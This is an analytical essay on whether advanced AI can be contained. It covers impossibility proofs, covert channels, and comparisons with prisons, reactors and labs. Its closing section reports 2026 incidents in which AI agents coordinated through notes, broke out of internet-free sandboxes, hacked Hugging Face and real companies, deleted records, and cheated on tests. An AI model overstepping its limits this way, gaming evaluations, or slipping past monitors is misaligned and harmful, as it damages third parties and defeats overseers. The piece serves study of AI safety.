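Some of their practical advice already conflicts. Hugging Face tells defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing remotely, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. A hospital that followed Hugging Face's advice might have to buy its own chips, but Barnett would prefer it to rent computing.

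## Whether mathematics proves containment impossible

Pessimists have little direct evidence that a superintelligence would find flaws its keepers had missed, but they wouldn't need it if mathematics proved that containment must fail. In 2021 the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors published *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, whose proof is correct but concerns a much more demanding kind of containment than operators need. Many readers took it as proof that any containment must fail. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation where two of the co-authors worked, announced in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that controlling such an AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

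### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints a single word, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It can be much harder to tell which kind a program is. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because someone who has watched it for a year still doesn't know whether it will stop tomorrow.

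The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

If someone had a perfect halting-checker, a programmer could write a program called Contrary that contains a copy of the checker and applies it to Contrary's own text. If the checker outputs "finishes", Contrary loops forever. If it outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. Either output is wrong, so the checker isn't perfect. It might still be right about almost every program people actually write.

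### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and his co-authors asked whether a perfect harm-checker could exist, meaning a procedure that takes any program and input and decides whether running them would harm people. Their proof turns a question about halting into a question about harm:

1. Take any computation, and suppose someone wants to know whether it finishes.
2. Write a larger program that runs this computation in isolation and, if it finishes, carries out a harmful action.
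3. The larger program does harm if the computation finishes, and does none if it doesn't.
4. A perfect harm-checker would therefore reveal, for any computation, whether it finishes.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is short and easy to read, but nobody can currently certify that it is safe.

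To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and his colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. Checking the AI then includes checking every program it might run.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also concludes that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, the theorem rules out a procedure that can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Superintelligence is such a property, if someone can define it precisely. But so is playing chess better than any human, and people noticed when programs reached that level because the programs won. Tests are much better at showing that an AI has an ability than that it lacks one, since it might do badly on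 purpose, but that difficulty doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

### Refusing whatever nobody can verify

In the 2021 paper, a superintelligence is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A guard who blocks every program prevents all harm but fails by this definition, because some of the programs were harmless. If containment only means keeping an AI's effects within its operators' limits, the guard has succeeded, though not usefully. Sawsan Haider also argues that the halting problem and related results prove containment impossible. Haider starts from a similarly demanding idea of complete control, which includes being able to predict everything the AI does.

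Alfonseca and his co-authors narrowed their claim. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* said "such containment" was impossible, and the published abstract changed this to "total containment". The published version adds that, at best, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

Operators who care mainly about safety can err on the side of refusing to run an AI. Co-author Iyad Rahwan told the Max Planck Society that nobody would know whether a containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the program unusable. That is a serious problem if the AI runs during the analysis, but operators can leave the AI off until they have a verdict and treat a day without one as a refusal.

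Pérez-Acle shows that if the programs a gatekeeper of this kind has to allow are of a recognisable type, it can approve all of them and nothing forbidden, without having to determine whether every other program is forbidden. The eBPF verifier already does this for programs that extend the core of an operating system, admitting the ones it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

Any gatekeeper that never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program for any reliable set of rules. The program searches for evidence that the rules approve it, does the forbidden thing if it finds any, and otherwise does nothing. Reliable rules can't approve it, so it never acts and is therefore safe. An adversary can use this trick to make the gatekeeper reject a safe program, but not to make it approve a harmful one.

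How much usefulness the operators lose depends on the programs and the rules. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest reliable rule on complete sets of tiny machines. This rule approves only machines that contain no forbidden operation anywhere. It approved 72% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47% of those with five.

A gatekeeper that approves any program that behaves well in a short test will refuse fewer programs, but it can let harmful ones through. Pérez-Acle tried this on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones. This is less reassuring about a superintelligence,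 which might write a program that waits until the test is over to do harm.

These guarantees also require someone to specify the forbidden action. "Never opens a network connection" is fairly easy to specify, but "never harms humans" is not. The 2021 proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that a harmful instruction already exists.

People can disconnect an AI from the internet without predicting what it will do. The 2021 proof even relies on the assumption that the inner computation can do no harm while it has no contact with the outside world. The Max Planck Society likewise accepts that people could cut an AI off from the internet and all other devices, but objects that this would make the AI less useful. That objection is the safe-but-useless dilemma again, and computability theory doesn't strengthen it.

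### Particular programs

The main published criticism, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It argues that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

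CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to work on. Designers could make an AI more predictable than a person by limiting which programs it can run.

Alfonseca and his co-authors had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that engineers can formally verify only highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is an unproven judgement about what useful AI requires.

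They also point out that billions of ordinary programs run without any formal guarantee and that people use their smartphones anyway, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but the theorem can't be the reason for it, because the theorem applies to smartphones too. The relevant difference is that a superintelligence, unlike a phone's calendar, might look for ways around its restrictions.

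Since 2021, developers have mostly moved away from the design that CSER had in mind, and AI agents now write and run their own code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that an agent inherits the halting problem from its tools. Approving each tool in advance doesn't solve this if one of them runs whatever program it receives, because a dangerous program can then arrive as data. Two agents that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. For example, one agent might only send a number, while the other does something dangerous only when it receives that number. Franco and Gershenson conclude that nobody can completely verify that an agent is safe, not that safe agents are impossible.

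Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from parts that engineers have already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also want every system to be guaranteed to finish running. An ordinary neural network meets that condition, because each run takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. A second program can then judge each output and replace any bad one with a harmless one. The guarantee depends on how well this second program judges outputs, and Melo and colleagues say that defining that program is the main practical difficulty.

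CSER therefore has the stronger argument about what mathematics allows, but Franco and Gershenson more accurately describe what developers are building.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If nothing disturbs it, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, watching until one of these happened would settle any question about its behaviour. But even for a memory of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the number of possible states has about 2,400 digits.

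A checker can often take a shortcut, but not always. Pérez-Acle adapts the Contrary program by giving it a time limit. Before the time runs out, the program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers quickly is wrong about this program, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes work for about as long as the time limit. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for agents with limited memory and running time. Deciding whether such an agent is safe can be as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

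The objection that computers are finite is correct, but it doesn't give operators a practical way to check every program. They may do better to run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it, rather than predict whether it will. To do that, though, they have to know every way the program could carry out the action.

### Listing every way out

Computer scientists worried about such routes long before superintelligence became a concern. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing the data to anyone but the customer.

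Lampson wanted rules that would confine any program. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. The constraint can hold even if nobody can predict what the program will try to do, so Lampson's goal is not the kind of thing Turing ruled out.

Forbidding a program to call on any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because programs need services from the system they run on, and those services can give them ways to pass information out. He divided the routes into storage that other programs can read, legitimate outputs such as the customer's bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. The bill illustrates the pessimists' premise that any useful channel can also carry something unwanted.

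Someone has to list the routes before they can be blocked. Lampson thought the number of routes was surprisingly large but "certainly not infinite", and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His examples were meant to cover every kind he could think of.

He was still fairly hopeful, arguing that trustworthy system software could block all the kinds of channel he had listed, though perhaps with high overhead. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert ones seemed to slow a computer down unreasonably.

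Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A tight limit would keep an AI from sending out its own weights, as with the oracle restricted to multiple-choice answers, but it would do much less to protect a password. At one bit a second, a 100-character message at eight bits per character would get out in just over 13 minutes.

### What a network connection adds

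Lampson's problem supports the argument from connectivity better than the 2021 theorem does. The theorem is equally true of a computer on the internet and one in a sealed room, so it doesn't show why a connection would help an AI escape. It also doesn't depend on the AI being clever, since the program in the proof only has to run a computation, then follow one instruction.

Connections can make Lampson's problem much harder, because each system that an AI's computer deals with may add routes of its own, and two systems together may create routes that neither has alone. Ten connected systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A more capable AI is also more likely to find a route that its keepers left off their list.

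Lampson gives good reasons to expect gaps in the keepers' list of channels, but he doesn't prove that every list has a gap. The list might be complete for a simple machine with no network connection. His channels also carry information to someone outside who is already waiting for it. An AI with no accomplice would need a route through which it could change something, and many leaks would be useless for that. We would need evidence from real systems, rather than computability theory, to learn how often keepers overlook such a route.

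## What prisons, reactors and laboratories do and do not show

There is no superintelligence to study, so people look for evidence about containment in things that societies already confine, usually prisoners, nuclear reactors and dangerous viruses. Writers on both sides use these comparisons, and the prison comparison supports opposite conclusions depending on which prisoner the writer has in mind.

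### Holding people who want to leave

Supporters of containment sometimes point out that societies routinely confine intelligent agents. Prisoners often outnumber their guards, and some are cleverer than them, yet few escape. A wall doesn't need to be intelligent to hold someone. And if an AI were too clever for human guards, its keepers could use other AIs to guard it.

Figures for England and Wales show that this works well for people. The prison service, HMPPS (2026), recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026, about one for every 6,200 of the 87,342 prisoners held at the end of that year (Ministry of Justice, *Offender management statistics quarterly*, 2026). All 14 prisoners escaped from staff escorting them outside prison. Contractors lost only 11 prisoners in 589,420 escort journeys. Prisoners in Category A, the highest security class, have escaped only twice in 29 years.

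Many more prisoners got out in other ways. In the same year, 78 walked away from open prisons, where no physical barrier held them, and 51 failed to return from temporary release. Staff released another 192 by mistake, for example after miscalculating a sentence. With the escapes, that makes 335 people, or about one for every 260 prisoners. Staff errors account for more than half. If AI containment is similar, an AI may get out more often because its keepers make mistakes than because it outwits them.

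Prisoners also have their own reasons to stay. HMPPS counted 404,005 temporary releases that year, and prisoners broke the conditions in 925 of them, fewer than one in 400. Most prisoners on temporary release presumably expect to be free before long and don't want to be punished for running. An AI has no release date to wait for. Training might give it another reason to accept its limits, but then a good record would be partly due to the training rather than the containment.

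Critics of the comparison argue that the first container for a superintelligence should be compared with the first prison, because it won't have centuries of practice behind it. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) gives this argument some support. England and Wales had 125 escapes in the year to March 1996 and 12 in the year to March 2025. Prisons had decades to improve, and society could survive the escapes in the meantime. Developers can get some practice by containing weaker AIs first, but what they learn from clumsy escape attempts may not help them contain a system that makes skilled ones.

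AI guards would have some advantages over human ones, since they don't get tired and could read everything the contained AI writes. But developers may build a guard from the same model as the AI it watches, which has no equivalent in a prison. Such a guard may overlook the same things as the contained AI. Like a corrupt prison officer, it might also take the contained AI's side, as the University of California research on models that acted to preserve one another suggests.

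### Running an empire from a cell

Pessimists about containment point to prisoners who kept exercising power outside prison. In 2023, Chris Said's *The El Chapo model of AI containment* suggested using such examples to answer people who ask how software trapped inside a computer could do much damage. The Mafia boss Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from his cell, and Vincent Basciano ordered attacks on his enemies from prison. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, led his cartel through surrogates while in prison and bribed nearly everyone there so that he could eventually escape. Yudkowsky and Soares briefly make the same comparison.

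These cases show that a prisoner who can only communicate can still do harm, but they don't show that an AI could easily do the same. The bosses already had organisations, money to pay people and frightening reputations when they went to prison. An AI would have to build all of that from inside, although a popular assistant talks to far more people than any prisoner does. The bosses are also a biased sample, because people rarely write about those whose gangs ignored them after the arrest.

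Prison staff in England and Wales found illicit mobile phones on 11,916 occasions in the year to March 2026. They found 15,375 phones in total, about one for every six prisoners. Many of the owners probably just wanted to call home, so these figures don't measure crime. But nobody broke out of a prison that year, and together these facts show that a prison system can keep people in far more reliably than it can keep them from talking to outsiders.

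Said argues that developers guard AI less strictly than the Mexican prison guarded El Chapo. Only a few people could speak to him, whereas anyone on the internet can talk to an AI. The prison also kept him off the internet, while AIs have read most of it and can still search it. There was only one El Chapo, but when developers release a model's weights, anyone can copy the AI, modify it and run it anonymously. Said asks why a powerful AI agent should have weaker security than the high-security Colorado prison that now holds El Chapo.

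The Colorado prison supports the engineers' case, since it holds El Chapo, who escaped from a laxer prison. But the United States doesn't want anything from him, so his jailers don't have to choose between containing him and making use of him, as an AI's operators would.

### An adult guarded by small children

In *Life 3.0*, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, the physicist Max Tegmark asks readers to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except them. A group of kindergartners has locked the reader in a cell and asked for help in making humanity flourish. Explaining everything to the children would be frustratingly inefficient, so the reader has a reason to escape even without disliking them.

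Tegmark uses this story to explain why Prometheus, the fictional superintelligence in his book, would try to break free. Impett reports in *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would be bound to succeed eventually. The story improves on Vinge's locked house in one respect, because Tegmark's prisoner understands things the guards can't, rather than just thinking faster. It also illustrates Russell's point that a task can provide a motive to escape.

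The story is much weaker as evidence that escape would succeed. The adult grew up outside the cell and knows how locks work and how five-year-olds behave, while an AI's keepers can choose what to tell it. The children also didn't make the adult, and they can't read a record of the adult's reasoning or return the adult to an earlier state and try a different question, as an AI's keepers might be able to. Readers are also likely to want the prisoner to get out, because they imagine themselves as the prisoner and know they mean the children well. Keepers of an AI would have no such assurance about its intentions, which is one reason to keep it confined even when it is probably right about the inefficiency.

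### Reactors

People who compare AI to nuclear power are usually arguing for better containment. In 2025 James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a design for holding powerful AI models that might turn against their operators. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard institute that Mickens directs, likened it to the containment structures at nuclear power plants.

A containment structure is a strong, sealed building around a reactor. Engineers estimate the highest pressure that an accident could produce and build the walls to withstand more than that. Steam pushes on every part of the wall, and its pressure doesn't depend on where the welds are weakest or when inspectors are present.

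Even without an adversary, several barriers can fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors.

Reactors are also easier to contain because they can supply electricity while the dangerous material stays inside. In the most common design, water flows past the fuel in a closed loop and passes its heat through metal tubes to separate water, whose steam drives the turbine. Nobody has an equivalent of those tubes for AI, because its useful and harmful outputs are both information.

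The history of reactors may teach us more about the people who run containment systems than about what those systems contain. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test for which operators had switched off some of the safety systems. OpenAI had also disabled safety systems for the evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that the security researcher Dan Guido called that incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Its consequences were incomparably smaller than Chernobyl's, but in both cases people removed one protection to run a test and relied too heavily on those that remained. People can make this mistake whether or not what they are containing is intelligent.

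### Laboratories

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. According to *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, an article on the US guidelines, the level depends on how easily a microbe infects people, how sick it makes them, how readily it spreads, where it comes from and what work researchers plan to do with it. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. At level 4, staff wear pressurised suits and work behind airlocks.

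The article suggests adapting some of these criteria for AI by replacing infectiousness with how easily and quickly a model can copy itself. You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels* reports that Anthropic has already modeled its own safety thresholds on biosafety, partly because it wanted the precautions decided before the work began. The blogger Ric Richardson goes further and writes that biosecurity has "already solved" the problem.

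Laboratory containment is unreliable even for microbes. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent, though usually less consequential than deliberate misuse. Some have been serious. In 1978, nearly a year after the world's last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that came from a university laboratory. Microbes sometimes evolve past a defence, but they don't know they are in a laboratory and can't study its staff or procedures to find a way out.

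Pessimists can argue that if people can't reliably contain a mindless virus, they are unlikely to contain something cleverer than themselves. That argument has some force, but a virus is harder to contain than an AI in other ways. It is invisible, it can leave a laboratory inside an employee who feels well, and it multiplies in anyone it infects, whereas an AI needs a specialised computer.

Choosing a containment level is also easier for a known virus than for a new AI model. Biologists know from long experience what Ebola does to people, so they know what level of laboratory it needs. The developer of a new model has to choose the containment before tests have shown what the model can do, which is a reason to start with more than seems necessary.

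Still, the laboratory is a better comparison for testing an AI than the prison or the reactor. Virologists keep live virus inside the lab and publish what they learn, and a developer could likewise keep an AI on an air-gapped system and publish the test results. Rules modelled on laboratories would therefore suit dangerous evaluations much better than products, which go out to customers.

### Calls for similar rules in 2026

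After the July incident, many people joined Gold in comparing AI testing with virus research. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reported that security researchers had begun to call such failures AI lab leaks. It argued that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, whereas an agent needs only an open connection. This fairly describes how fast an agent can reach another company. But COVID was so hard to contain because it spread from person to person. When the July models broke into Hugging Face, they did not, as far as anyone has reported, leave copies of themselves that went on to infect others.

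In her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retold the year's AI incidents as virus leaks from competing laboratories and imagined the public demanding an investigation after each one. She writes that governments regulate real virology at several levels and that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. She is defending her own profession, and the record of laboratory accidents is worse than her account suggests, but she is right that virology is regulated more strictly than AI.

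Other writers have compared AI development with gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion piece, assumes that such research caused a pandemic, which nobody has established. In *Regulate or die!* (2026), Honigsbaum also writes that the warnings about AI recall the gain-of-function debate, but asks whether they are overblown. Both fields deliberately study dangerous abilities, and people in both disagree about whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

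Governments have sometimes settled that question by forbidding the work. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, noted that the US health department banned "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the same week that Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during safety tests. A ban on dangerous AI tests would have a drawback that the virus ban doesn't. Virologists who obey their ban don't create a more infectious virus, but a developer that skips a test still has the model and knows less about it.

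The proposals in Washington mostly took other forms:

- Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for regular independent safety testing, compulsory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that it would make the largest developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most capable models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.
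- In September senators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design products in ways that minimise catastrophic risk, and to submit to federal assessments.

The Kill Switch Act resembles reactor regulation more than biosafety because it depends on operators being able to shut a system down, which they can do with a reactor but not with a virus. The Act would also require developers to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators after an incident, which makes sense only because an AI is a file that somebody can store and run again.

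AI Central complained that none of the September proposals dealt with how developers build sandboxes or run hazardous evaluations. Those proposals included OpenAI's call for national standards and a plan by Anthropic's chief executive to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The complaint is a little too sweeping, because an outside evaluator might well notice a badly isolated test. But a biosafety manual specifies the airlock, and none of these proposals specified an equivalent for AI tests. The people who invoked laboratories in July wanted rules for how to do the dangerous work, while legislators mostly offered oversight of the companies doing it.

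### Prisoner, pathogen and AI

The comparisons differ mainly in which features of an AI they leave out.

| | Prisoner | Pathogen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be copied? | No | Yes, it multiplies inside hosts | Yes, exactly, by anyone with its weights |
| Does it plan against its keepers? | Sometimes | No, though it can evolve | Current models sometimes act against their operators' wishes; a superintelligence might plan far ahead |
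| Do its keepers ask it to do outside work? | Occasionally | No | Yes, that is usually why they built it |
| Does it think faster than its guards? | Not by much, if at all | It doesn't think | Often |
| Can its keepers inspect, pause or reset it? | They can search and watch a prisoner, but not pause or reset one | They can examine and freeze a sample, but not an outbreak | Yes, as long as they control every copy, though they understand only part of what they see |

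People disagree most about whether today's models plan against their operators. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing organisation Palisade Research, said in *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the July models understood that OpenAI didn't want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway." He also thought that the model got out before it had a plan for using the internet. If he is right about both, the incident is good evidence that a model will ignore its operators' wishes, but weak evidence of a long-term plan to be free.

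Comparing containment to prison makes it look easier than it is when the comparison ignores copying. Of the 14 people who escaped in England and Wales, ten were no longer at large 30 days later. If ten copies of an AI were loose, and each independently had the same 10-in-14 chance of being found within a month, the probability of finding all ten would be only about 3%. Finding one copy might help investigators recognise the others, so the true probability could be higher. But while a police search ends when the fugitive is caught, catching nine of the ten copies may achieve very little, because the tenth would still be loose.

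The prison comparison also encourages people to focus on escape. Guards can detect most prison escapes by counting the prisoners. But an AI can persuade a customer to do something reckless without its weights leaving the servers where they are stored. Someone who judged containment by whether the weights had moved would miss this failure.

In other ways, the prison comparison makes containment look harder than it is, because AI developers have powers that no jailer has ever had. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) reported the suggestion that researchers could slow an AI's thinking by slowing its processors, which would remove the main advantage of Vinge's prisoner. But keepers who slow an AI to a thousandth of its speed also wait a thousand times as long for its answers. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay subtitled "How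 to build an AI prison", Yampolskiy thinks that secure long-term confinement is unlikely even with such powers.

AI developers can also repeat a test under the same conditions, which a prison warden cannot do. If a warden leaves a door unlocked to see whether an inmate will walk out, the inmate will remember it, so a second test would not be the same. A developer can restore a model to the same state and give it the same opportunity to escape a thousand times. If the model would take that opportunity 1% of the time, a thousand runs would almost certainly reveal it. If it would do so only 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63%. Repetition adds almost nothing, though, if the model recognises the test and behaves well every time.

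Finally, a fugitive can sleep in a barn and steal food, while an AI needs suitable hardware, power and someone to provide both.

### What an analogy can establish

Some people who write about AI risk would drop most of these comparisons because they think an analogy suggests a detailed model of AI that nobody has, and that people choose analogies for the mood they create. A worried writer might compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is cute when young but may attack you as an adult, while a calmer writer might compare it to raising a golden retriever. Neither has given a reason to think that AI resembles one animal more than the other. On this view, anyone using past cases as evidence should collect all the relevant ones and count how they turned out, and otherwise should argue directly about how AI systems work.

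The complaint applies quite well to prisons. El Chapo's escapes and the orderly English prison are both real, and a writer who mentions only one steers the reader toward a conclusion. The complaint also explains why the escape rate of one in 6,200 is almost no evidence about AI. The rate counts every case, but all of them are human beings, who can't be copied and mostly expect to be released.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives probably the best reply in *Ant Aligned Humans*. He argues that a superintelligence would probably have options no human could have imagined, so a human can't give a direct example of one. He therefore asks how ants might have tried to make humans serve their interests. Ants could not have listed the things to forbid, because they have no concept of most of what people do. This reply justifies using analogies to explain what kind of thing could go wrong,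 but it doesn't make the outcome any more probable, since ants never had the chance to design us, read our thoughts or test us first.

Even direct arguments depend on a comparison, because nobody can observe a superintelligence. Forecasts based on current AI assume that future systems will be like present ones, only better. That comparison may be closer than one with chimpanzees, but anyone making it still has to say where it might fail. A sensible habit is to compare each analogy with a rival and ask which features of AI favour one over the other.

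An analogy can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Prisons show that a clever captive doesn't always get out, El Chapo's case shows that a captive can do harm from a cell, and laboratory leaks show that strict rules don't prevent every accident. Comparisons are also useful for finding questions that people had forgotten to ask, such as whether staff might release the wrong prisoner. But they can't show how likely a particular container is to fail. A better way to estimate that is to count how often containers that held AI have failed.

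## What the sandbox failures of 2026 show

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases of their models acting on the open internet in ways nobody had authorised. Most of the detail comes from the companies' own reports, which are often unflattering, although each company was investigating itself. Both also asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to review the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). These cases are probably not the only ones, since Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* also mentions breaches by models from Google DeepMind and Meta.

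### OpenAI's offline agents

The sandbox failures at OpenAI began during ordinary training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. On May 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files. OpenAI had blocked its internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a different file. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some of them had used the service to reach the internet, with help from notes that others had left.

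An internal team noticed some of this, but even in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. They had two clearer warnings by then. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call traced it to the test and said the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Staff discovered the takeover on July 5, shut the service off and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked.

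Hacking tests restarted on July 7. According to OpenAI's log, agents were on the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. They had found a separate flaw in the service, one that OpenAI hadn't known about.

While taking the ExploitGym test, the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to look for them. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. In less than 13 hours they got from one of these units to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. They took credentials, private data and code, and used four accounts belonging to other people at outside services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

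Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's own research systems. The following day the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they might be investigating the same incident. By the time of the alert, agents had been getting onto the internet for 11 days, or nearly eight weeks counting from May 26. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what it had missed.

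In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been running with fewer refusals than usual and without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its products. The company did this to measure the most the models could do. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The same models are therefore probably less risky in ordinary use than the incident suggests. But developers test what their strongest models can do before release with the safeguards off, so the version in the sandbox is the least restrained one.

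The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

Training had made this worse. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received full credit. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, a research prototype, to be unusually persistent.

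The agents achieved only one of the five conditions that people call escape, network reach. They controlled machines at another company, but the models kept running on OpenAI's chips.

### Anthropic's tests, left online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each one, Claude had to break into a made-up company's computer and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

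Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. The model recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used what it got from that system to reach the company's database. During the incident, the model also tried and failed to find money for a phone number it needed.

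An internal research model looked over about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by July 30, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic staff found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. After this discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

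These searches provide the closest thing we have to a failure rate. The July cases involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. All seven runs together amount to about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts. Neither figure measures the chance that a container will fail, because most of those runs presumably never combined an open connection with a task that the model couldn't finish as intended. The number of runs also matters, because a company that runs its models hundreds of millions of times should expect an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per run to happen hundreds of times.

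Anthropic has changed its mind about what went wrong. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault lay more in the set-up than in what the models were inclined to do. The main evidence was that Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

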